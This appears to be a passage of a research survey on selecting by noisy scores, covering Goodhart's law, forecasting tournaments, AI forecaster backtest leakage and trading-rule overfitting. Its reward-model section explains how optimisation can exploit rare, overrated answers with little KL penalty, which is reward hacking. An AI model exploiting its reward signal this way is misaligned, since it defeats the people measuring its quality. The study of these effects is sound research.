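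Choosing the top scorer still works under some distributions of skill and luck. If both are normally distributed, average skill keeps rising as selection gets stricter, even though the correlation between skill and past record within the accepted group shrinks very slowly towards 0. If both have power-law tails and the tail for skill is heavier, that correlation approaches 1, so the record becomes more informative as selection gets stricter.

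### When the error depends on the target

Under the theorems of Kwa and colleagues, when a score's error is independent of true quality, picking the top scorer is at worst equivalent to picking at random. A reader of an earlier post by Thomas and Kwa, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, objected that this hardly deserves the word "catastrophic". Thomas and Kwa replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing an old skill while learning a new one. Another reader thought independence implausible in the cases that matter most. For example, an expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but be taken in by a skilfully manipulative one, and that error is little like random noise.

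When skill and luck are not independent, light tails no longer guarantee that selection works. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which skill is standard normal. Luck is normal with a variance of 4 for candidates with skill between −1 and 1, and zero for everyone else, whose records are therefore exact. As the threshold rises, the accepted candidates come almost entirely from the middle group, because a mediocre candidate with great luck is far more common than one with enormous skill. Average skill approaches 1, because candidates in this group with skill close to 1 need the least luck. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the error doesn't affect their conclusion. If every candidate's luck had a variance of 4, average skill would rise without limit, so making the best candidates' records more accurate makes selection worse here.

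Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens when skill and luck are both normal with covariance c. For a high threshold t, the average skill of accepted candidates is about

t × (σ_S² + c)/(σ_S² + σ_L² + 2c)

If skill varies more than luck, average skill always rises with t. They call this result *benign* because skill keeps improving even though its correlation with the record within the accepted group goes to 0. If luck varies more and tends to be worst for the most skilled, average skill can fall as t rises. For example, with standard deviations of 1 for skill and 2 for luck, and a covariance of −1.5, a record of 4 implies an average skill of −1. A chooser could notice this early, because skill and the record would be negatively correlated among ordinary candidates too.

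When errors have heavy tails, the problem can go unnoticed until selection is severe. In another of their examples, the target averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and candidates with low targets are prone to huge errors. In one version, errors exceed x with probability 1/x², and the candidates with such errors have an average target of 1/x². Accepting only records above 100 therefore gives an average target of about 0.0001. If errors instead exceed x with probability 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001, so at this threshold the lighter tail does more harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that the loss can be unlimited when the target has no lower bound. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target, so checking its average and spread would not reveal that its tail gets heavier as the target gets worse.

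El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation program to show how dependence might arise. The program suggests items, learns whether the user wants more or less of some quality, and adjusts. The user's taste drifts towards what the program has already shown. They drew 100,000 versions of the program and scored each with a test that underestimated this drift. Test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best true score available was 56,539. The scoring rule exaggerates the contrast because it gives up to 100,000 points for a single almost perfect suggestion, which builds heavy tails into the results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider the simulation compelling evidence about practice.

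### Picking the best of n answers

Engineers who build language models face this problem when they use a *reward model*, a program trained on people's judgements to predict which answers people will like. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers and the engineer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. That score is the record, and the target is what people would really think of the answer.

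The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). To avoid the expense of human judges, they used one reward model as the "gold" standard and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then picked whichever of a language model's answers an imitator scored highest. As they picked from more answers, the gold score of the chosen answer rose at first and later fell. The same thing happened when they instead trained the language model to raise the imitator's score.

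Heavy-tailed error could explain the fall, so Kwa and colleagues checked the scores from two openly available reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The result was less clear for 30,000 strings of random words and word fragments, where one outlier might indicate a heavy tail. A light-tailed score usually, though not always, means a light-tailed error. If Gao's models are similar, errors independent of the target should not have made the gold score fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the target. The answers that fool a reward model most may tend to be bad ones. They also allow that a better search might find a heavy tail, or that Gao's models had one.

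Whether a common safeguard works also depends on the tail of the reward distribution. When engineers train a language model on a reward, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the trained model's answers. Suppose rewards originally average 0, and training moves a probability of c/t onto answers with rewards above t. The average reward rises by about c or more, while the divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(reward > t)). If P(reward > t) follows a power law, the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to 0 as t grows. The model can then get a large average reward from very rare, vastly overrated answers with almost no penalty. If P(reward > t) instead falls like e^(−t), the divergence stays near c, so the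 penalty still discourages this.

Kwa and colleagues tried to find such answers for Starling. The highest-scoring text they found got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35. Best-of-n selection has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so an engineer could pick the best of about 1.7 million answers at the same divergence. The loophole was therefore not worth using in this case, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

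In later work seeking a safer measure of drift, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proved a 2025 theorem, cited in comments on Thomas and Kwa's post, that limits the gap between predicted and true reward using the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is the squared ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the original behaviour, minus 1. It rises sharply when training makes a rare answer much more common. For best-of-n, it grows like n/2, while KL divergence grows only like ln n.

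A standard inequality then limits how far the winner's expected error can be above the average error:

excess error ≤ σ_L × (n − 1)/√(2n − 1)

This holds for any error with finite variance, even one that depends on the target, if the n answers are independent draws. The limit is 7.0 standard deviations for 100 answers and 71 for 10,000, so the guarantee is most useful when n is small. If the errors were normal, the largest of 100 would average only 2.51 standard deviations.

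*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further and argues that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimisation on principle, because they cannot locate in advance the point at which more of it becomes harmful. The theorems support the claim that a good overall correlation does not reveal this point. But a chooser who can measure the target can look for it by selecting harder in steps and checking the winners on fresh cases each time, much as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. The argument for limiting optimisation on principle is strongest where nobody can measure the target, or where one bad choice would be irreversible.

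### Hidden costs

In the examples so far, heavy tails have mostly made selection riskier. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) describes a danger that is worse when tails are light. A program searches many business strategies, such as ways of pricing insurance, for the highest risk-adjusted return. Customers or regulators may punish the company for using some of these strategies once they find out, and the program ignores that cost. Beale and colleagues call such strategies unethical, and cite an estimate that banks have paid $276 billion in penalties for misconduct.

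Suppose a program picks the strategy with the highest apparent return, and ethical and unethical strategies have similar true returns. The program leaves out the hidden cost of unethical strategies, so their returns look higher than they are, by an average of Δ. If hidden costs also vary, the apparent returns of unethical strategies are more spread out, by a factor of 1 + γ. For example, suppose returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, 1% of strategies are unethical, Δ is 0.5, and γ is 0. Then about 4% of strategies with apparent returns above 3 are unethical, as are about 11% of those with apparent returns above 5. As the number of strategies grows, the highest apparent return tends to rise, and the chance that the winning strategy is unethical approaches 100%.

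Beale and colleagues measure the effect by dividing the odds that the winning strategy is unethical by the odds that a randomly picked one is. If this ratio is 10 and 5% of strategies are unethical, the program has about a 35% chance of choosing an unethical one. With normally distributed returns, the ratio grows without limit whenever Δ or γ is positive. If the chance of a return above x instead falls like 1/x^ν, the ratio levels off at (1 + γ)^ν. For ν = 7, that is about 1.4 when γ is 0.05 and 17 when γ is 0.5. Δ drops out because a fixed advantage is negligible next to the enormous returns at the top.

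This fits the earlier results about skill. With light tails, selection strongly favours any trait that raises the record, so the chooser gets both more skill and more hidden harm. Luck decides the winner when the tails are heavy, so a small fixed advantage from either source matters little. Returns that look normal therefore don't protect the chooser against harm that nobody has measured.

The argument depends on the assumption about true returns. If unethical strategies also tended to earn less before any penalty, they could be rarer at the top than in the whole set. A company can check this by inspecting the k strategies with the highest apparent returns and comparing them with a random sample. Beale and colleagues also give a formula for estimating the overall share of unethical strategies from the top group alone. If a fraction p of the top group is unethical and the odds ratio is Υ,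 the overall share is roughly p/((1 − p)Υ + p). Finding 35 unethical strategies in the top 100, with a ratio of 10, would suggest about 5% overall. Beale and colleagues advise against relying closely on such estimates, but the inspection is still worthwhile because it covers the strategies that the program is most likely to choose.

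## Do the forecasters with the best records stay the best?

A forecasting tournament asks many people for probabilities on the same questions and ranks them once the outcomes are known. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) found by simulation that the winner can fall outside the best forecasters in the field, even though the more accurate of two forecasters usually gets the better score.

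The simulated tournament has 300 contestants and 100 yes-or-no questions with true probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95. Each contestant has a fixed error e, which rises evenly from 0 for the best contestant to 0.3 for the worst. When the true probability is p, the contestant answers p + e or p − e at random. A contestant's total score is the sum of their Brier scores on the 100 questions, and lower is better.

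When two contestants are compared, the more accurate one usually finishes ahead. A contestant with an error of 0.1 beats one with an error of 0.15 in 78% of tournaments, and a perfect forecaster beats the contestant with an error of 0.1 in 87%. But the most accurate contestants never win the whole tournament, and the winner is most often ranked around 100th in accuracy.

Aldous explains this with a simpler case in which every true probability is one half. A perfect forecaster always says 0.5 and scores 25.0 whatever happens, where lower scores are better. Someone who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1 (Aldous gives 0.98), and therefore has around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. In a field of 300, a few contestants will have much better luck than they would need to do that.

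A short formula shows who benefits. If a contestant with error e leans the right way on 50 + d questions and the wrong way on 50 − d, the score is

25 + 100e² − 2de

Here d is pure luck, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The luckiest of 300 contestants has a d of about 14. Someone that lucky scores best with an error of 0.14, which gives a total of about 23. Roughly the 140th most accurate contestant has an error of that size. With an error of 0.01, the same luck would lower the total only to 24.7, because luck can hardly help forecasters who stay that close to the truth.

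The paradox weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. When Aldous reran the simulation with errors from 0.15 to 0.45, better forecasters won more often, though the very best still won less often than one might guess. Extra error worsens the score more for someone who is already inaccurate. Going from 0 to 0.05 adds 0.25 points to the expected score over 100 questions, while going from 0.15 to 0.2 adds 1.75.

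Aldous also points out that it is unrealistic to assume that contestants have no general tendency to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent across questions and people. The second assumption matters more. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so 300 of them don't get 300 separate chances to be lucky. Aldous concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only when the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities. That is probably the usual situation in world politics.

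### Evidence that skill lasts

The best-known evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters" and teamed them up for the next year. According to AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed the project, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and across all forecasters, accuracy in one year had a 0.65 correlation with accuracy in the next. Mellers and colleagues (2015) reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, although one would have expected them to regress to the mean.

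The 70% is higher than the correlation would suggest. If the scores in both years were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% would be in the top 2% again. Keeping 70% would take a correlation of about 0.95. Real scores may not be normal, but the gap more likely arose because the project changed the working conditions of the people it chose. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* describes how the elite teams shared news and questioned each other more than other forecasters did. So the 70% is evidence for selection and teamwork together, and it overstates what selection alone would achieve.

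Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied ordinary forecasters in a later IARPA tournament. In 2018, 326 volunteers worked on 188 questions, and their accuracy on the first 94 to be settled had a correlation of 0.36 with their accuracy on the rest. In 2019, with 547 paid workers and 398 questions, the correlation was 0.54. Measures that allowed for the difficulty of each question and the timing of each forecast had correlations of up to 0.40 in 2018 and 0.66 in 2019. If we treat 0.36 as the reliability, a volunteer who was 2 standard deviations above average on the first half should be about 0.7 above average on the second.

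Himmelstein and colleagues found that past performance predicted forecasters' later accuracy better than background details and test scores once about 20 questions had been settled. They repeated their predictions as more of the 2018 questions were settled. Before there were any results, they had only the background details and tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge, which explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. After 80 questions, the full model explained between 34% and 57% of the differences, depending on the measure of past accuracy used.

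The figure of 20 counts the questions that the tournament had settled, but the average participant answered only 14 of the 188. "Past performance" also included how active people were. Until the tournament had settled about 40 questions, the number of forecasts someone had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did, perhaps because good forecasters revise their forecasts often. In 2019, when the pay rules made everyone about equally active, past accuracy was the best predictor from the start.

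A forecaster's record predicts performance less well over longer gaps. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects results from many studies. When researchers split Good Judgment Project questions at random into two halves, forecasters' accuracy on the halves had a correlation of 0.75. But final rankings in successive seasons had a correlation of only 0.37 for one pair of seasons and 0.44 for another. For rankings by earnings on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. Two random halves cover the same months, so temporary circumstances, such as how much free time a forecaster had, affect both. The lower figures are therefore more relevant to an employer hiring for next year.

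Past accuracy is still the best predictor of performance. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's review, measures that didn't use past accuracy had a median correlation of 0.20 with performance. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that scores for the quality of forecasters' written reasoning did not beat past accuracy either.

### How both findings can be true

A tournament can rank the whole field well and still have a mediocre winner. In Aldous's simpler case, where every probability is one half, the part of the score due to skill is 100e². Its variance across the 300 contestants is 7.2, while the variance due to luck averages 3. The reliability is therefore about 0.71, higher than the Good Judgment Project's year-to-year correlation. Yet if the same people entered a second tournament, only about 4% of the top six would finish there again.

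This happens because squaring the errors brings the best contestants' expected scores close together. The 1st and 100th most accurate contestants differ by only 1 point, while the 200th and 300th differ by 5. Most of the correlation comes from bad forecasters who do badly every time. Someone choosing by such a record can therefore safely reject the worst candidates, but should put little trust in the order at the top.

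So the evidence against Aldous's extreme case is the 70% of superforecasters who kept their status, not the correlation of 0.65. Teamwork may account for much of that 70%, but it is unlikely to have raised the share from 4% by itself. The best real forecasters probably differ from the merely good ones by more than those in Aldous's model do, and fewer rivals beat them by luck because forecasters share some of their errors.

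### When only the winner gets a prize

A contestant can finish first more often by misreporting probabilities, even though honest reports give the best average score in expectation. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo et al., 2021) illustrates this with three forecasters and one event. The event has a 50% chance of happening, and Alice says 0.5, Bob 0.6 and Charlie 0.4. Alice is exactly right but cannot win, because Bob scores better if the event happens and Charlie scores better if it doesn't. If she says 0.61 instead, she wins half the time.

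The same logic holds over many questions. More extreme forecasts worsen the expected score but widen the range of possible scores, which helps in a large tournament because only an unusually good score wins. Contestants know this, and the winner of a 2017 basketball contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, admitted to shading the forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately tried to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

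Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that, contrary to a common assumption, honest forecasting isn't always the best strategy even when there are many questions. Weak forecasters gain by exaggerating, and a forecaster who is far ahead gains by moving towards the others' forecasts to protect the lead.

For example, a leader and a rival might forecast 100 events that each have a 70% chance of happening. The rival knows nothing and always says 0.5. If the leader honestly says 0.7, the leader wins when more than 60 of the events happen, which has a probability of about 98%. If the leader says 0.6 instead, more than 55 is enough, and the probability rises to 99.9%. With more questions, the leader would still do best to hedge, but the gain becomes so small that even a small reward for accuracy might keep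 the leader honest. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they could win and neither is sure what the other will report.

Witkowski and colleagues designed a contest that makes honesty the best policy. Each question is a lottery for one point, and whoever has the most points at the end wins. With n contestants, and a score of 1 minus the squared error, a contestant's chance of getting the point is

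(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

On every question, an honest forecast gives the best expected score and therefore the best chance of a point. Exaggerating no longer helps, because even an unusually good score on a question earns at most one point.

This method makes the results depend much more on luck. If 300 contestants answer 100 questions, and one is certain and right every time while the other 299 are certain and wrong every time, the perfect contestant gets 0.67 points in total on average and each of the others gets about 0.33. But at least one of those 299 will probably get three or more. Frongillo and colleagues proved that the number of questions it needs to find a near-best forecaster grows roughly in proportion to the number of contestants.

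A competition can use fewer questions if it draws the winner at random, with each contestant's chance proportional to exp(η × total score). When η is small, a contestant's chance of winning rises almost linearly with the score on each question, so the best report is close to the honest one. The number of questions needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants, the slowest growth any method could achieve even if everybody were honest.

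But a small η also makes the draw favour good forecasters only slightly in a short tournament. In Aldous's tournament, the expected totals of the best and worst contestants differ by 9 points. With η at 0.1, the best would be only about 2.5 times as likely to win as the worst. Most organisers still give the prize to the top scorer, and Monroe and colleagues note that organisers rarely use either alternative.

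### Choosing questions and timing

Outside formal tournaments, forecasters usually choose which questions to answer and when. In *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, Gregory Lewis explains that forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, can get an excellent Brier score by waiting until the day before a question closes and then predicting the obvious. Comparing each forecast with the crowd's removes some of this advantage, but it also rewards people who pick questions on which the crowd is weak. Lewis found that political questions tended to attract less able forecasters than technical ones.

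The site also scores each forecast every day until the forecaster changes it. People who beat the crowd can therefore raise their totals by answering more questions and doing so sooner. This is useful to the site, but it means the total partly measures effort.

Luck affects scores more when there are few questions, especially if they concern unlikely events. If the crowd says 2% and the true chance is 8%, a forecaster who says 8% will score worse than the crowd 92% of the time, and will come out ahead only over many such questions. Lewis's own rank varied from the top 0.1% to well below average on different sets of questions. Counting someone's best finishes is a particularly poor measure of skill, because overconfident forecasters get more very good results as well as more very bad ones.

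Statistical adjustment can remove some of these distortions. Himmelstein and colleagues used the first 60 questions of 2018 to predict accuracy on the last 64. Simple average accuracy correlated at 0.28 with the later results, and the measures that adjusted for timing correlated at 0.36 and 0.41.

### Small groups against the whole crowd

Someone who needs a forecast can average several people's answers instead of trying to identify the best forecaster. Averaging only the people with the best records has a drawback, because averaging cancels out individual errors and a small group cancels fewer of them.

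Suppose the best forecasters' individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and ordinary forecasters' errors have one of 0.2. If all the errors are independent, the average of the five best has an expected squared error of 0.01/5, or 0.002. The average of 200 ordinary forecasters has an expected squared error of 0.04/200, or 0.0002, which is ten times smaller. The result can reverse if forecasters share a bias. If the five share an error of 0.05 and the 200 share an error of 0.1, the expected squared errors become 0.0045 and 0.0102, so the average of the five is more accurate.

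Results from practice are mixed. On Metaculus, another public forecasting site, groups of the 5 to 30 forecasters with the best records did not clearly beat the median of everyone's forecasts. On questions with more than 200 forecasters, these groups did worse on average than the rest of the crowd. The Good Judgment Project had more success with its top forecasters. AI Impacts cites figures showing that teams of these superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%, though the team members worked together and were not just a subset of a crowd.

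Keeping everyone but giving better forecasters more weight is safer. In the 2018 tournament that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, the plain average had a Brier score of 0.271 on the 0-to-2 scale, and weighting people by past accuracy lowered it to between 0.238 and 0.251. Weighting by tests taken before the tournament did just as well, at 0.239. In 2019 the gain was smaller, from 0.339 to about 0.324, and past accuracy worked slightly better than the tests. Complicated ways of measuring skill added little to the crowd's accuracy in either year.

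### AI forecasters and questions about the past

A developer who wants to compare AI forecasters can ask them about future events and wait for the outcomes, but this may take months. The usual shortcut is a *backtest*, in which the developer asks the models about events that are already settled, as if from an earlier date. The models must have no access to information from after that date, which is hard to ensure.

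Some test questions reveal their own answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model can deduce that the answer is no from the fact that the question was settled by 2025. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had been settled early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. Questions that researchers write from news stories after the events can be even easier, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no answers right.

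Web search is another source of leaks. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but websites often update a page without changing its date. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) ran searches for 150 prediction-market questions while they were still open, then repeated the searches after the outcomes were known. Even with date filters, the later searches returned results that came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

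A model may also have learned the outcome in training. The usual check is whether it does better on events from before its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check doesn't work because it can't separate leaked answers from legitimate knowledge. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, probably because models know more about the world close to their cutoff.

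Even a small leak of the outcome can improve a forecasting model's score a lot. In Zhang and Stadie's model, a leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from what it would have been without the leak to the true outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − w, so the squared error falls by a fraction w(2 − w). For example, a forecast of 0.6 for an event that happens has a squared error of 0.16. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome raises it to 0.8 and reduces the squared error by 75%, to 0.04. When some forecasting models have more leaked information than others, choosing the best backtest score will favour those with the most.

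Zhang and Stadie check for leakage by comparing the model with something known to be clean. One method looks for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The other compares the change in the model's error with the change for a similar model that cannot have seen the answers. Among leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five other models that had looked suspicious under the usual check. A suspicious backtest may therefore be sound, but confirming that requires a clean comparison.

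Paleka and colleagues point out that even without leaks, a model can get a very good score by assuming one result of a major event, such as an election, because many questions from the same period depend on it. For example, 100 questions might each have a 90% chance of a yes if one party wins and a 10% chance if the other does, with both parties equally likely to win. A model that accounts for this uncertainty forecasts 0.5 on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A model that assumes the first party will win forecasts 0.9, and its expected score is 0.09 if that party wins and 0.73 if it loses. If several models assume each result, one of them will almost certainly get the best score, although its average over many such elections would be 0.41. Adding more questions about the same year doesn't help. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate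 periods, each with its own starting date.

Live tests avoid leaks, but many so far have been small. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) cites one with 12 models and 31 questions, which found no statistical difference between the models' combined forecasts and a human crowd's. *OracleProto* (2026) mentions a system whose developers added only one week of live forecasts to their backtests.

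By a rough calculation, 31 questions are enough to detect only a large difference in accuracy. If a forecaster always gives the true probability and the market is off by δ, the forecaster's squared error is lower by δ² per question on average. For events with a chance near one half, the standard deviation of this difference is about δ. The advantage therefore exceeds two standard errors only after about 4/δ² independent questions, which is 1,600 if the market is off by 0.05. For 31 questions to be enough, the market would have to be off by about 0.36. Finding no difference in so small a test is weak evidence that models and people are equally good.

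A model can also raise its score on live tests by copying human forecasts. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), leading models from 2024 had a Brier score of about 0.122 on market questions in the live test ForecastBench when they could see the crowd's forecast, and 0.136 when they could not. Paleka and colleagues suggest showing every model the market price and measuring how much the model's forecast improves on that price.

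Some researchers now test models on old questions using only material saved before the outcome. *Hindcast* (2026) uses a fixed archive of posts from the discussion site Reddit. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, by up to 23%, but worsened forecasts on entertainment questions because speculative posts about entertainment looked like evidence.

ForecastGym does the same with the search results that Tao and colleagues saved while their questions were open. Every language model they tested with those search results was less accurate than the market price. Changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models. A developer who lets each model use a different search service could therefore choose a model because it had better search results rather than better judgement.

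## How do trading rules and fund managers chosen on past returns do afterwards?

A forecaster needs months to build a record, but a researcher can test thousands of trading rules on old prices in an afternoon. Each test, called a backtest, simulates what the rule would have earned. The result is *in-sample* if the researcher used the same data to design or choose the rule, and *out-of-sample* otherwise. *Backtest overfitting* occurs when a rule fits chance patterns in the in-sample data, which can happen because someone tried many rules and kept the best.

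Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how few trading rules someone needs to test before the best one looks good by luck alone. Suppose ten rules have no skill, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Over one year, luck gives the measured ratios a standard deviation of about 1. The best of the ten then has an expected ratio of 1.57 by the paper's approximation (the exact figure is 1.54), but its expected ratio for the following year is zero.

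### How long does a backtest need to be?

Over y years the standard deviation of the measured ratio falls to 1/√y, so the best of N worthless rules has an expected ratio of m(N)/√y, where m(N) is the expected highest of N standard normal draws. Let R be the ratio that would persuade an investor. Setting m(N)/√y equal to R and solving for y gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length, in years:

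minimum length = (m(N)/R)²

Because m(N) is less than √(2 ln N), the minimum is always less than 2 ln N/R².

If a ratio of 1 would persuade the investor, trying seven independent rules on two years of data is about enough to produce one by luck. With five years of data, it takes about 45 rules. A researcher who has tried 100 rules has an m(N) of 2.51 and therefore needs 2.51², or 6.3, years of data. Trying 1,000 rules raises this only to 10.5 years. If a ratio of 0.5 would persuade the investor, the researcher with 100 rules needs 25 years, because halving R quadruples the years of data needed.

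A worthless rule can still look good in a backtest of the minimum length. With 45 worthless rules and five years of data, the best Sharpe ratio averages 1 and exceeds 1 in about 44% of searches. Cutting that to 5% would take a little over nine years of data. Bailey and colleagues themselves call the minimum necessary but not sufficient. However, their formula assumes that the rules are independent, so it overstates the length needed when the rules are slight variations on one another.

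In one of their examples, they generated about four years of random daily prices and searched for the best monthly trading pattern, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of some 8,800 combinations had a ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. By the formula, the best of about 100 independent rules would be expected to do as well over four years. Testing the other 8,700 combinations added little, presumably because so many made nearly the same trades.

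An investor can use the formula only if the researcher discloses how many rules they tried before finding the winner, and Bailey and colleagues complain that almost no researchers do.

### Can a good backtest predict losses?

In the case described so far, a rule chosen for its lucky past returns earns nothing afterwards, on average. Bailey and colleagues argue that it can lose money when good and bad runs offset each other.

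Their simplest case requires every rule to have the same average return over the whole period, in-sample and out-of-sample together. If the in-sample part is a fraction δ of the period, then

overall average = δ × in-sample average + (1 − δ) × out-of-sample average

If every trading rule averages a zero return over two equal periods, a rule that gains 2% a month in the first must lose 2% a month in the second. The best rule in-sample is therefore the worst out-of-sample. This reversal follows from assuming a zero average, which real trading rules need not have.

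In the more realistic case, a rule's total profit fluctuates around a long-run level. At each step it keeps 99.5% of its distance from that level and receives a new random shock. On average, half of any distance disappears after ln 2/(−ln 0.995), or about 138 steps, and 92% disappears after 500. A search for the highest profit picks the rule that happens to be furthest above its level, so a rule $100 above its level should lose about $92 over the next 500 steps.

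The rules and predictors in the studies below mostly went on earning something, but much less than before. Bailey and colleagues' conclusion that a good backtest by someone who ignores overfitting is a sign of losses to come therefore goes too far as a general claim. It may be right for a rule that did well by buying into a bubble. They list bursting bubbles, crowded trades and economic cycles among the possible causes of such reversals.

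### What happened to real trading rules

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) compared backtests with later results for 888 algorithms that users had written on Quantopian, a website for amateur and professional traders. Each algorithm had at least six months of out-of-sample data. The in-sample Sharpe ratio explained only about 2% of the variation in the out-of-sample ratio. In-sample volatility, the amount by which returns vary, explained 67% of the variation in out-of-sample volatility. The backtests therefore predicted an algorithm's risk well but its risk-adjusted return very poorly.

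They also found that the more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell below its backtest. Overfitting would produce this pattern, which is harder to explain by a bad year in the markets than the shortfall alone.

Yet the ten algorithms with the best in-sample ratios beat 92% of random portfolios of algorithms out-of-sample. This fits well with the 2% of variation explained, which implies a correlation of about 0.14. The top ten of 888 average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean in-sample, so they should average about 0.37 above it out-of-sample. Averages of ten randomly chosen algorithms have a standard deviation of 1/√10, or 0.32, so the top ten should beat about 88% of them.

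The 2% also makes the backtests look worse than they were, because six months is a very short test. Luck alone gives a six-month Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing every true ratio would explain only 11% of the variation in the six-month ratios.

Trading contests offer some further evidence of skill. Guecioueur (2023), in *Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification*, studied a dozen contests on a similar website, Quantiacs, where entrants submit code and cannot change it after the contest starts. In many of the contests the median entrant had a negative Sharpe ratio. In ten contests the top tenth had ratios above 1.4, but some entrants would do that well by luck. The same people's entries also did better out-of-sample as they gained experience, which is stronger evidence of skill. Beginners'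 programs traded on familiar figures such as unemployment and exports whether or not these predicted returns, and more experienced entrants made better use of the figures that did.

Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) summarises a study by Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez of 215 trading strategies that 17 investment banks sold to clients. The average strategy had 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live results. The median fall in the Sharpe ratio from the backtest to the live period was 73%. Only 18 of the 215 strategies matched or beat their backtests, and 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio in the live period.

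Luck in choosing among worthless rules probably doesn't fully explain why the strategies did worse in live trading. Over 10.7 years, a bank would have to try about 1,100 independent worthless rules before it could expect the best one to have a Sharpe ratio of 1. The live periods must also have overlapped a good deal, so a few bad years for this kind of investing could have hurt many of the strategies at once. But bad years don't obviously explain why the most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. A complex rule has more settings for its designer to adjust. By Bailey and colleagues' count, seven on-off settings make 128 rules, enough to expect a best Sharpe ratio of 2.6 in a one-year backtest even if every rule is worthless.

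In backtests, the returns of strategies meant to profit from cheap shares moved with the returns of cheap shares, but this link disappeared once the strategies went live.

### When other investors read the research

A rule can also stop working because people use it. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, found a way to separate this effect from luck. They collected 97 characteristics that researchers had reported as predictors of stock returns, such as a company's size or its recent share-price gains. For each one, they tracked the returns from buying the 20% of stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against the 20% with the lowest.

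Studies are usually published several years after their data end, 56 months later on average in this sample. Returns from those months are new data, but most investors haven't read the study yet. If a predictor looked good partly because of luck or because it was picked from many candidates, its returns should fall as soon as the original sample ends. If investors learn about it from the journal and trade on it, its returns should fall again after publication.

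| Period | Return per month | Fall from original sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.58% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.43% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.25% | 58% |

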